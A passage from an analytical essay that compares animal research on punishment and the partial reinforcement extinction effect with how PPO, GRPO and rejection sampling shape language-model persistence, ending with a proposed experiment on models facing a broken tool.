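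The direct and competitive models of punishment both build on the matching law, which Klapes (2020), in *Predicting and Testing a Contemporary Quantitative Model of Punishment*, traces to Richard Herrnstein's 1961 experiment with pigeons. Food became available on each of two keys after unpredictable intervals, and the next peck on that key collected it. The share of pecks on each key roughly matched the share of food from that key. The direct model subtracts punishers from the rewards on the same key, while the competitive model adds them to the rewards on the other key.

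Suppose one key yields 60 pieces of food an hour and the other 20, so the bird makes 75% of its pecks on the first. The experimenter then adds ten shocks an hour to each key, each strong enough to cancel one piece of food. The two models predict opposite changes:

- direct: (60 − 10) / (60 − 10 + 20 − 10) = 83%
- competitive: (60 + 10) / (60 + 10 + 20 + 10) = 70%

Shock and grain have no common unit, so in 1978 Farley and Fantino added a conversion rate that turned shocks into "negative food units". In 1980, de Villiers and Farley each ran a test in which pigeons received equal shocks on two keys, one of which gave more food. Most of the birds shifted toward that key, as the direct model predicts. In another experiment, Farley found that all six pigeons pecked less in total when he added shocks, whereas the competitive model predicts more pecking.

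Critchfield, Paletz and colleagues (2003), in *Punishment in human choice*, extended the comparison to students who clicked a mouse to earn money and sometimes lost it. According to Klapes, each gain or loss was eight cents, and the direct model fitted better for all four people in one experiment and seven of nine in another. But when he and his colleagues reanalysed the data, the direct model wasn't clearly better than a version of the matching law that left out the losses.

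More recent evidence is also mixed. Fontes (2025), in *Punishment and dynamic choice*, found that equal punishment increased preference for the richer option, but more frequent punishment didn't increase it further. The direct model doesn't easily explain the second result. Lie and Alsop (2007), in *Reinforcement and Punishment in Behavioral Models of Signal Detection*, had students judge whether a display had more blue or yellow objects, and their preliminary results favour the competitive model. On balance the direct model has more support, though neither model describes all the data well.

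### Competition in a softmax

A language model converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Lowering one logit therefore raises the probability of every other option. If three answers have probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, lowering the second answer's logit by 1 changes them to 29%, 27% and 44%. Raising the other two logits by 1 gives the same result, so direct and competitive suppression are equivalent for a single choice.

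A softmax need not behave as the competitive model predicts. Suppose a learner with two options, trained by REINFORCE, makes 1,200 pecks an hour on the pigeons' schedule. When 75% of its pecks are on the richer key, it gets a net 50 units of reward from those 900 pecks and 10 units from the 300 on the other key. The richer key yields more per peck, so training raises that key's share of pecks. The average update reaches zero when both keys yield the same amount per peck, at 1,000 pecks and 200, which is the 83% share that the direct model predicts. The calculation assumes that food and shocks keep arriving at the same rates, which is roughly true on these schedules as long as the learner still tries both keys.

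A softmax can't reproduce the fall in total pecking that Farley observed unless doing nothing is one of its options. Herrnstein made a similar assumption for animals with a single lever, treating everything else the animal could do as the alternative. Bradshaw and colleagues used his equation in 1978 to study four people who pressed a lever for pennies and sometimes lost one. When presses could lose money, the estimated total amount of behaviour stayed the same and the estimated reward for other behaviour rose, as the competitive account would predict.

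The effect of a penalty depends on the available alternatives in both animals and models. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, rats were better able to withhold punished cocaine responses when they could nose-poke for sugar instead. Likewise, penalising a wrong token helps a model only if its other likely tokens are good. The alternatives are easier to study in models. Dunham (1971) complained that researchers usually inferred an alternative response from the absence of the punished one, and said they needed to measure it independently. With a language model, a researcher can read the probability of every possible next token before and after an update.

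### The relative weight of gains and losses

Losses often affect people more than equal gains. *Testing the Validity of a Matching Law-Based Estimation of Punishment Sensitivity* (Klapes, 2016) describes an experiment that Rasmussen and Newland published in 2008, in which people gained or lost four cents at a time. Rasmussen and Newland compared each person's preference between two options before and after adding losses to one. The measure of preference fell to about a third of its earlier value, and they concluded that losing a penny is three times as punishing as earning one is reinforcing.

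The figure of three is uncertain. The matching law poorly fitted four of the five data sets that included losses, perhaps because each set covered only three pairs of schedules. Klapes changed the procedure in several ways but couldn't get consistently good fits. Studies of gambles usually find a ratio closer to two. Ventura (2022), in *Asymmetry of Gains and Losses in Human Decision-Making and Choice*, found that losses had a larger effect than gains in nearly everyone, but with striking differences between individuals.

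GRPO has no fixed asymmetry of this kind, because the rarer outcome in a group gets the larger advantage. A lone failure among seven successes has an advantage seven times as large in magnitude as each success's, and the ratio is the same for a lone success among seven failures. Developers can add an asymmetry, as Zhu and colleagues did when they gave successes a tenth of their usual weight, but it is then a setting of the algorithm, not a measurement of how the model responds to loss.

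### Hard cases

A lone failure among seven successes is the clearest candidate for punishment. Its GRPO advantage is −2.65, its reward is far below the group mean, and a different answer would probably have passed. Still, the group's update doesn't discourage attempting the task. It penalises only what set the failure apart, because the rollouts' equally weighted effects on shared steps cancel. By contrast, a rat that finds the goal box empty has usually done nothing different from its rewarded runs.

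An all-fail group under GRPO resembles plain nonreward and meets none of the three definitions of punishment. With a baseline taken over the whole batch, each failure can get a negative update, but if the model can't solve the prompt, these updates cancel on average. Whether they count as punishment depends on whether the functional definition applies to a single update or to many together.

With graded rewards, even a success can get a negative update. Suppose a checker scores programs by the share of tests they pass, and a group of four scores 1, 1, 1 and 0.6. The last program has a GRPO advantage of −1.73. If the other three had scored 0, its advantage would have been +1.73. People also seem to judge outcomes by their context. According to *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, avoiding a loss takes on a positive value when the expected outcome is negative.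 Under REINFORCE without a baseline, each time the 0.6 program is sampled, the update makes it more likely. But if the model's average reward is 0.9, the program's logit still falls on average, because the better programs gain more.

Scoring a failure −1 instead of 0 makes no difference under GRPO if the only other outcome is a success. It does matter if there is a third outcome. Suppose a group of eight contains one right answer, four wrong ones and three in which the model says it doesn't know, and "I don't know" always scores 0. If the developer only subtracts the mean, these are the advantages:

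| Score for a wrong answer | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| −1 | +1.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |

With the score of −1, training favours declining to answer over answering wrongly, which resembles the avoidance in Solomon's definition. The agents that Li and Shi trained with penalties alone went further and stopped acting. This avoidance shows which behaviour scores higher, and it can occur without anything being unpleasant for the model.

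### Whether the word adds anything

A developer might object that "reward" and "punishment" are only names for the sign of a weight change. An advantage is a number that multiplies a gradient, so once its sign is known, there seems to be nothing more to learn about whether the update is a punishment.

A behaviour analyst could answer that the functional definition requires only that a consequence make the behaviour it follows less frequent. By that definition, the passer-by's remark about bad parking was a punishment whatever the driver felt, and a low reward is a punishment if it makes an answer less frequent.

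The answer is good but incomplete, because punishment is defined by how often the behaviour occurs later, and the sign of one sampled update doesn't determine that.

The functional sense of "punishment", a consequence that makes a response rarer, also doesn't separate the model from the rat, as the argument requires. If an empty goal box makes a rat even slightly less ready to run, the box is a punishment in that sense too, and partially rewarded rats persist anyway. Shock is a punishment in the stronger sense of an aversive event, but a negative update isn't, so the third premise is plausible only in the functional sense.

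## Which explanations of animal persistence apply to PPO, GRPO and rejection sampling

The four-step argument concludes that the comparison with partially rewarded animals fails for PPO and GRPO and could hold only for rejection sampling. Its premises about punishment don't establish this, but the conclusion could still be true because a training method may lack something that makes animals persistent. Depending on the explanation, the PREE requires an expectation of reward that outlasts the trial, a memory of how the last trial ended, or an internal state, such as frustration, that can come to precede reward. A method that lacks what an explanation requires can't produce the effect that way, whether or not failed rollouts get a negative update.

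### Expectations, memories and internal states

Of the three methods, only PPO stores an expectation from one rollout to the next, in its critic.

The critic still can't do everything an animal's expectation can. Lowe and colleagues point out that in standard actor–critic systems, which include PPO, the critic's prediction can't prompt a response and only supplies the error that trains the actor. In their own model of the PREE, an expectation of no reward can prompt a response, and the model keeps separate estimates of the reward's size and the probability that it will be omitted. A critic that outputs a single number gives the same value to a certain reward of 0.5 and a 50% chance of a reward of 1, although only the uncertain reward is ever omitted.

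Temporal-difference learning is the standard way to learn predictions of future reward from prediction errors. Like the Rescorla–Wagner model, it doesn't produce the PREE, according to *Uncertainty-Dependent Extinction of Fear Memory in an Amygdala-mPFC Neural Circuit Model*. Models that do produce it add features such as arousal or separate states, or estimate the outcome's probability statistically.

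PPO, GRPO and rejection sampling don't give the model a memory of how its last rollout ended. A model's internal activity depends on the text in its context, so a reaction to failure can affect what the model does next only if the failure appears in that text. The table therefore lists events within a single rollout separately.

| Explanation of the PREE | What it requires | PPO | GRPO | Rejection sampling | Inside one rollout, any method |
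|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | An expected reward, and an unpleasant reaction that later precedes reward | Expectation only | No | No | A sign of failure can precede reward, but it may not be unpleasant |
| Memory of the last outcome | A cue from the last outcome when the next response pays | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hard-to-notice change | A way to tell from recent outcomes that reward has stopped | No | No | No | Yes |
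| Count of missing rewards | A stored reward rate and a running count | Rate only | No | No | The text shows the count, but the weights must hold the rate |
| Expectation of omission | An expectation of no reward that can prompt a response | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Arousal | A stored expectation, and faster learning after a surprise | Expectation only | No | No | No |
| Momentum | A response that frequent reward makes harder to disrupt, and a disruption that grows with the old reward rate | Roughly | Resistance only | Resistance only | No |

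The entries for momentum come from the softmax. A negative update barely lowers the logit of a response that is already very likely, so frequent reward makes a response harder to disrupt under all three methods. After reward stops, PPO's critic disrupts the response more if reward used to be frequent, while GRPO and rejection sampling make no update and so don't disrupt it.

Between rollouts, rejection sampling has less of the mechanism needed to resemble partial reinforcement than PPO does. The conclusion that only rejection sampling could resemble it therefore puts the methods in the wrong order. Within a rollout, the three methods look much the same.

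### Two meanings of "trial"

A trial for a rat in a runway is one run and its outcome, but for a language model it could be a whole rollout or a single attempt within one. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes the usual setup for training on human preferences, in which the model picks one token at a time but the full sequence counts as the action and gets a single reward. If the rollout is the action, it is natural to treat it as the trial too, and the obvious mapping between pass rates and reward schedules makes this assumption.

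On that reading, a model can't learn that success sometimes follows failure. Suppose it fails a task and then passes it a minute later. A rat would start the second run remembering the empty goal box, but the model starts both rollouts from the same prompt, which doesn't show that the first attempt failed. Training may have changed the weights in between, but the new weights affect every later rollout, so they can't serve as a cue for what to do specifically after a failure. GRPO also generates all the rollouts in a group from the same weights, so within a group there is no previous outcome to remember. An agent that saves notes from one task to the next would be an exception if its notes recorded the failure.

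Time also affects animals and models differently. In animals, the partial reinforcement extinction effect is weaker when extinction is delayed (*Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect*, 2022). The paper starts from evidence that memories of nonreward fade over a delay. Saved weights don't change over time, so a model would be as persistent a year after training as on the day training ended.

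If a trial is instead one attempt within a rollout, the model does have a memory, because the earlier attempts are in its context. For example, in the puzzle game with the key and the hammer that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used, the key might jam on the first try in all eight rollouts of a group. In four rollouts, the agent tries the key again and opens the chest, while in the other four it uses the hammer and runs out of moves. If GRPO only subtracts the group mean, the winning rollouts have an advantage of +0.5 and the losing ones −0.5. If the rollouts are weighted equally, the updates on the first try cancel. The remaining updates make the model more likely to try the key again when its context ends with a failure.

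Rats rewarded on only some trials learn in much the same way, if Capaldi is right that the memory of an empty goal box becomes a cue for running. A model whose key always worked wouldn't learn this, because its context would never contain a failed try followed by a success. Like a rat rewarded on every trial, it wouldn't have learned to keep going when it first failed.

Rejection sampling also trains a model on failures of this kind, because it discards rollouts that end in failure but keeps failures that come before a success. In an example from JetBrains Research, an agent that eventually fixed a bug wrote a faulty line in a script at its fifth step and corrected it at its seventh. A model trained on the complete rollout learns to imitate the correction in a context that includes the error. It also learns to imitate the faulty line, unless the developer masks that step.

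PPO's updates within a rollout are the most like an animal's prediction errors. Suppose the critic predicts 0.8 at the start and 0.6 after the key jams, and the second try earns a reward of 1. With one-step advantages, the first try gets −0.2 and the second gets +0.4. The jam counts as worse than expected, but PPO still makes the model more likely to try again after it. GRPO would give both tries the same advantage.

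### When persistence is the better choice

Within a rollout, the rate of failure can affect persistence without any frustration. A player who knows that keys often jam learns little from one failed try, while a player whose keys have never jammed can conclude at once that something has changed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues give formulas for the ideal player's belief that the key will never work and for the point at which the hammer becomes the better bet. Their keys jam 20% of the time in normal games, and in the version considered here the key never works in 5% of games. The same formulas give these results for other jam rates, if the player has one attempt left:

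| How often a normal key jams | Failed tries before the hammer is the better bet |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 |
| 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |

The ideal player therefore shows a PREE, for the reason the hard-to-notice explanation gives. This suggests that training that improves a model's choices should make it more persistent when its tools are less reliable. Training with a form of GRPO improved choices in the puzzle game, closing 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the starting models and the best possible policy. But the keys jammed at the same rate throughout, so the experiment didn't test this prediction.

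The experiment did vary how often a key never works, and this had the opposite effect. When a key had a 5% chance of never working, a first try succeeded 76% of the time, and the trained models' probability of using the hammer after one failure was 10%. When the chance was 30%, a first try succeeded 56% of the time, and the probability of using the hammer after one failure was 84%. The models gave up sooner on the key that worked less often, which was the better choice because a failure was more likely to be permanent. They had already learned to do this from the games on which they first trained, since the hammer probabilities before reinforcement learning were 22% in the 5% case and 67% in the 30% case.

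Persistence inside a rollout may therefore depend less on how often attempts fail than on whether trying again usually helps. In a runway with partial reward, an empty goal box is a weak predictor of whether the next run will bring food. An agent that often encounters broken tools it can't fix might learn to give up quickly, even if its success rate is the same as that of an agent with tools that fail intermittently.

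What a model learns this way can also carry over to other situations. Rats that become persistent in one apparatus are often more persistent in another. In the puzzle game, some models learned a general rule of trying the other tool after the usual one failed. One model never tried the other tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of trying it there rose by 93 percentage points. These models learned to switch tools, but a habit of trying again might carry over in the same way.

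However, the model has to succeed with the new behaviour before training can reinforce it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated, before training, how many groups should contain at least one rollout that switched tools and won. Runs had an even chance of learning to switch when that number was about 35, and about a 10% chance when it was 10. These figures are specific to this game, but the same limit should apply to persistence, because a model that always gives up after one failure can't earn a reward for trying twice.

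### Withdrawing the reward during training

Extinction in animals has no exact counterpart in a deployed model. A rat keeps learning while it runs to empty goal boxes, but a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so only its context can make it stop. Continuing to train the model after the checker starts rejecting every answer would be closer to animal extinction.

GRPO and rejection sampling would then make no updates, whatever the earlier pass rate. Neither method would produce extinction, so there can't be a PREE. This assumes that the developer removes the penalty for drift, trains on no other prompts and doesn't reuse old rollouts. If the developer reuses stored successes, rejection sampling keeps strengthening a response that no longer works.

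A baseline that remembers past rewards behaves differently. Suppose the baseline V is a running average that loses a fraction a of its value after each unrewarded trial. The advantages are then −V, −V(1 − a), −V(1 − a)² and so on, and their sizes add up to

V × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] = V / a

If a is 0.1, the total negative push is 10 after continuous reward, when V starts at 1. After 50% reward V starts at 0.5, and the total is 5. The table shows how the push accumulates:

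| Unrewarded trials | After 100% reward | After 50% reward | After 25% reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

Suppose two policies start out equal, and each stops responding after a total push of 4. The continuously rewarded policy stops after 5 trials and the partially rewarded one after 16. This looks like the PREE, and it results from the negative updates that were supposed to invalidate the comparison. A policy previously rewarded on only 25% of trials would never stop.

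But this calculation is only an illustration, because it ignores the score factor, ∇log π. That factor determines how much each advantage changes the model, and it also raises the probability of responses that weren't sampled. When no response earns a reward, these changes cancel on average, whatever the value of V.

The model therefore reliably learns to give up only if giving up gets more reward than trying. Suppose a model tries a task on 90% of rollouts and gives up on the rest. If trying gets no reward and giving up gets 0.2, the logit for trying changes by −0.018 on average, whether V is 1 or 0.5. So with fresh samples and small steps, the old reward rate doesn't affect how quickly the model stops trying on average. It can affect single runs, and also the average if the developer takes large steps or reuses old samples.

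Even without this problem, V/a would be a poor model of the animal effect, because it implies that persistence rises steadily as reward becomes rarer. In *Value Learning and Arousal in the Extinction of Probabilistic Rewards*, ten rats took food pellets from tweezers that held one on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of trials. Each rat experienced all four rates in separate sessions, and at the end of each session the tweezers were presented empty until the rat had ignored them five times in a row. With 20 training trials per session, the rats took longer to stop after 50% reward than after either 25% or 100%. The paper cites earlier research in which persistence did rise steadily as reward became rarer, but only after extensive training.

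The effect of earlier trials on a running average also fades too quickly to explain animals' persistence. After 22 rewarded trials in a row, a baseline of 0.5 has risen above 0.95, and the advantage of partial reward is almost gone. But Calef, Choban and colleagues' rats remained more persistent after a period in which every run brought food. Because the average stores only one number, it also can't represent whether successes tended to follow failures.

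The closest animal counterpart to a negative update may be an inhibitory association, a learned link through which a signal suppresses a response. Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, connect such links to the PREE. If they are right, learning not to respond helps explain persistence in animals, so a training method's use of negative updates doesn't by itself rule out comparing it to animal learning.

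### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested the partial reinforcement extinction effect in language models trained with PPO, GRPO or rejection sampling. The puzzle game experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues comes closest, but they didn't compare reward rates or test PPO.

Simulations with simpler agents have come close in other ways. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), an agent chose between a lever that gave a reward of 1 half the time and leisure that always gave 0.1. For the next 750 trials, the lever gave no reward and leisure sometimes gave 1.1. The simulation varied the first phase from 100 to 2,000 trials but kept the lever's reward rate at 50%, so it tested the effect of overtraining.

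A test also needs to check which actions the agent still tries, because an agent that no longer tries alternatives looks persistent whatever its reward schedule was. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes agents with settings that produced behaviour resembling anxiety or addiction. After the researchers removed such a setting, some agents kept their old policy because it still earned enough reward, and they never returned to the situations that would have shown them a better one.

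A direct test could start with copies of one model that already performs a simple task reliably, such as fetching a record with a software tool. The experimenters would train the copies with PPO, GRPO or rejection sampling, omitting no rewards for some copies and a random 50% for others. Random omission would make the reward schedule independent of what the model writes, just as the schedule in a runway experiment is independent of what the rat does.

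The omissions should take two forms. In the hidden form, the model completes the task correctly, but the training algorithm records a reward of 0 on half of the rollouts. In the visible form, half of the tool calls return nothing, and the model earns its reward if it retries and gets the record. Only the visible form puts a failure before a success in the model's context. Every copy should also be trained on the same small share of tasks in which the tool is permanently broken and the model earns the reward by reporting this, so that all the copies learn that stopping can earn a reward.

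Before the test, the copies must be equally likely to use the tool. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), partial reward made people choose an option more often in extinction, but this effect was much smaller than the drop it caused during training. So without matching, a difference in how well the copies learned the task could hide a difference in persistence. Matching is especially important with GRPO, because a model that always succeeds and always gets the reward receives no updates, while randomly omitting rewards keeps raising and lowering the probability of its correct answers.

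The experimenters would then fix the weights, break the tool for good and count the attempts before each copy stops. They could also read the probability of stopping after each failure, which is more precise than counting. The competing accounts predict different results:

| Account | Hidden omissions | Visible omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines break the comparison | 50% group persists longer only with rejection sampling | 50% group persists longer only with rejection sampling |
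| The model learns that success follows failure | No difference | 50% group persists longer with all three methods |
| Persistence depends only on whether stopping has paid | No difference | No difference |

Three methods, two rates and two forms of omission make 12 conditions. Each would need several training runs, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that near the threshold for learning to switch tools, two runs with the same settings could end with opposite results. Ten runs per condition would make 120 runs. The experimenters should also calculate the best time to stop, to distinguish a sensible response to an unreliable tool from excessive persistence.

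Two more groups could separate the effect of the order of failures from the effect of their number. Both would make four tool calls per rollout, two of which fail, and earn the same final reward. The failures would come first in one group and last in the other. If the group with early failures persisted longer, the rate of reward couldn't be the reason.

The same design could test mild punishment by subtracting 0.1 from the final reward for each failed call. A rollout that failed twice and then succeeded would earn 0.8, far more than the 0 for giving up on a working tool. Under GRPO with only the mean subtracted, that rollout's advantage would be +0.4 in a group with rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, but −0.15 if the other three rollouts had succeeded on the first call. If copies trained with this penalty still persisted longer than copies whose tool always worked, they would resemble Brown and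 Wagner's rats, which became more persistent after shocks on half of their runs.
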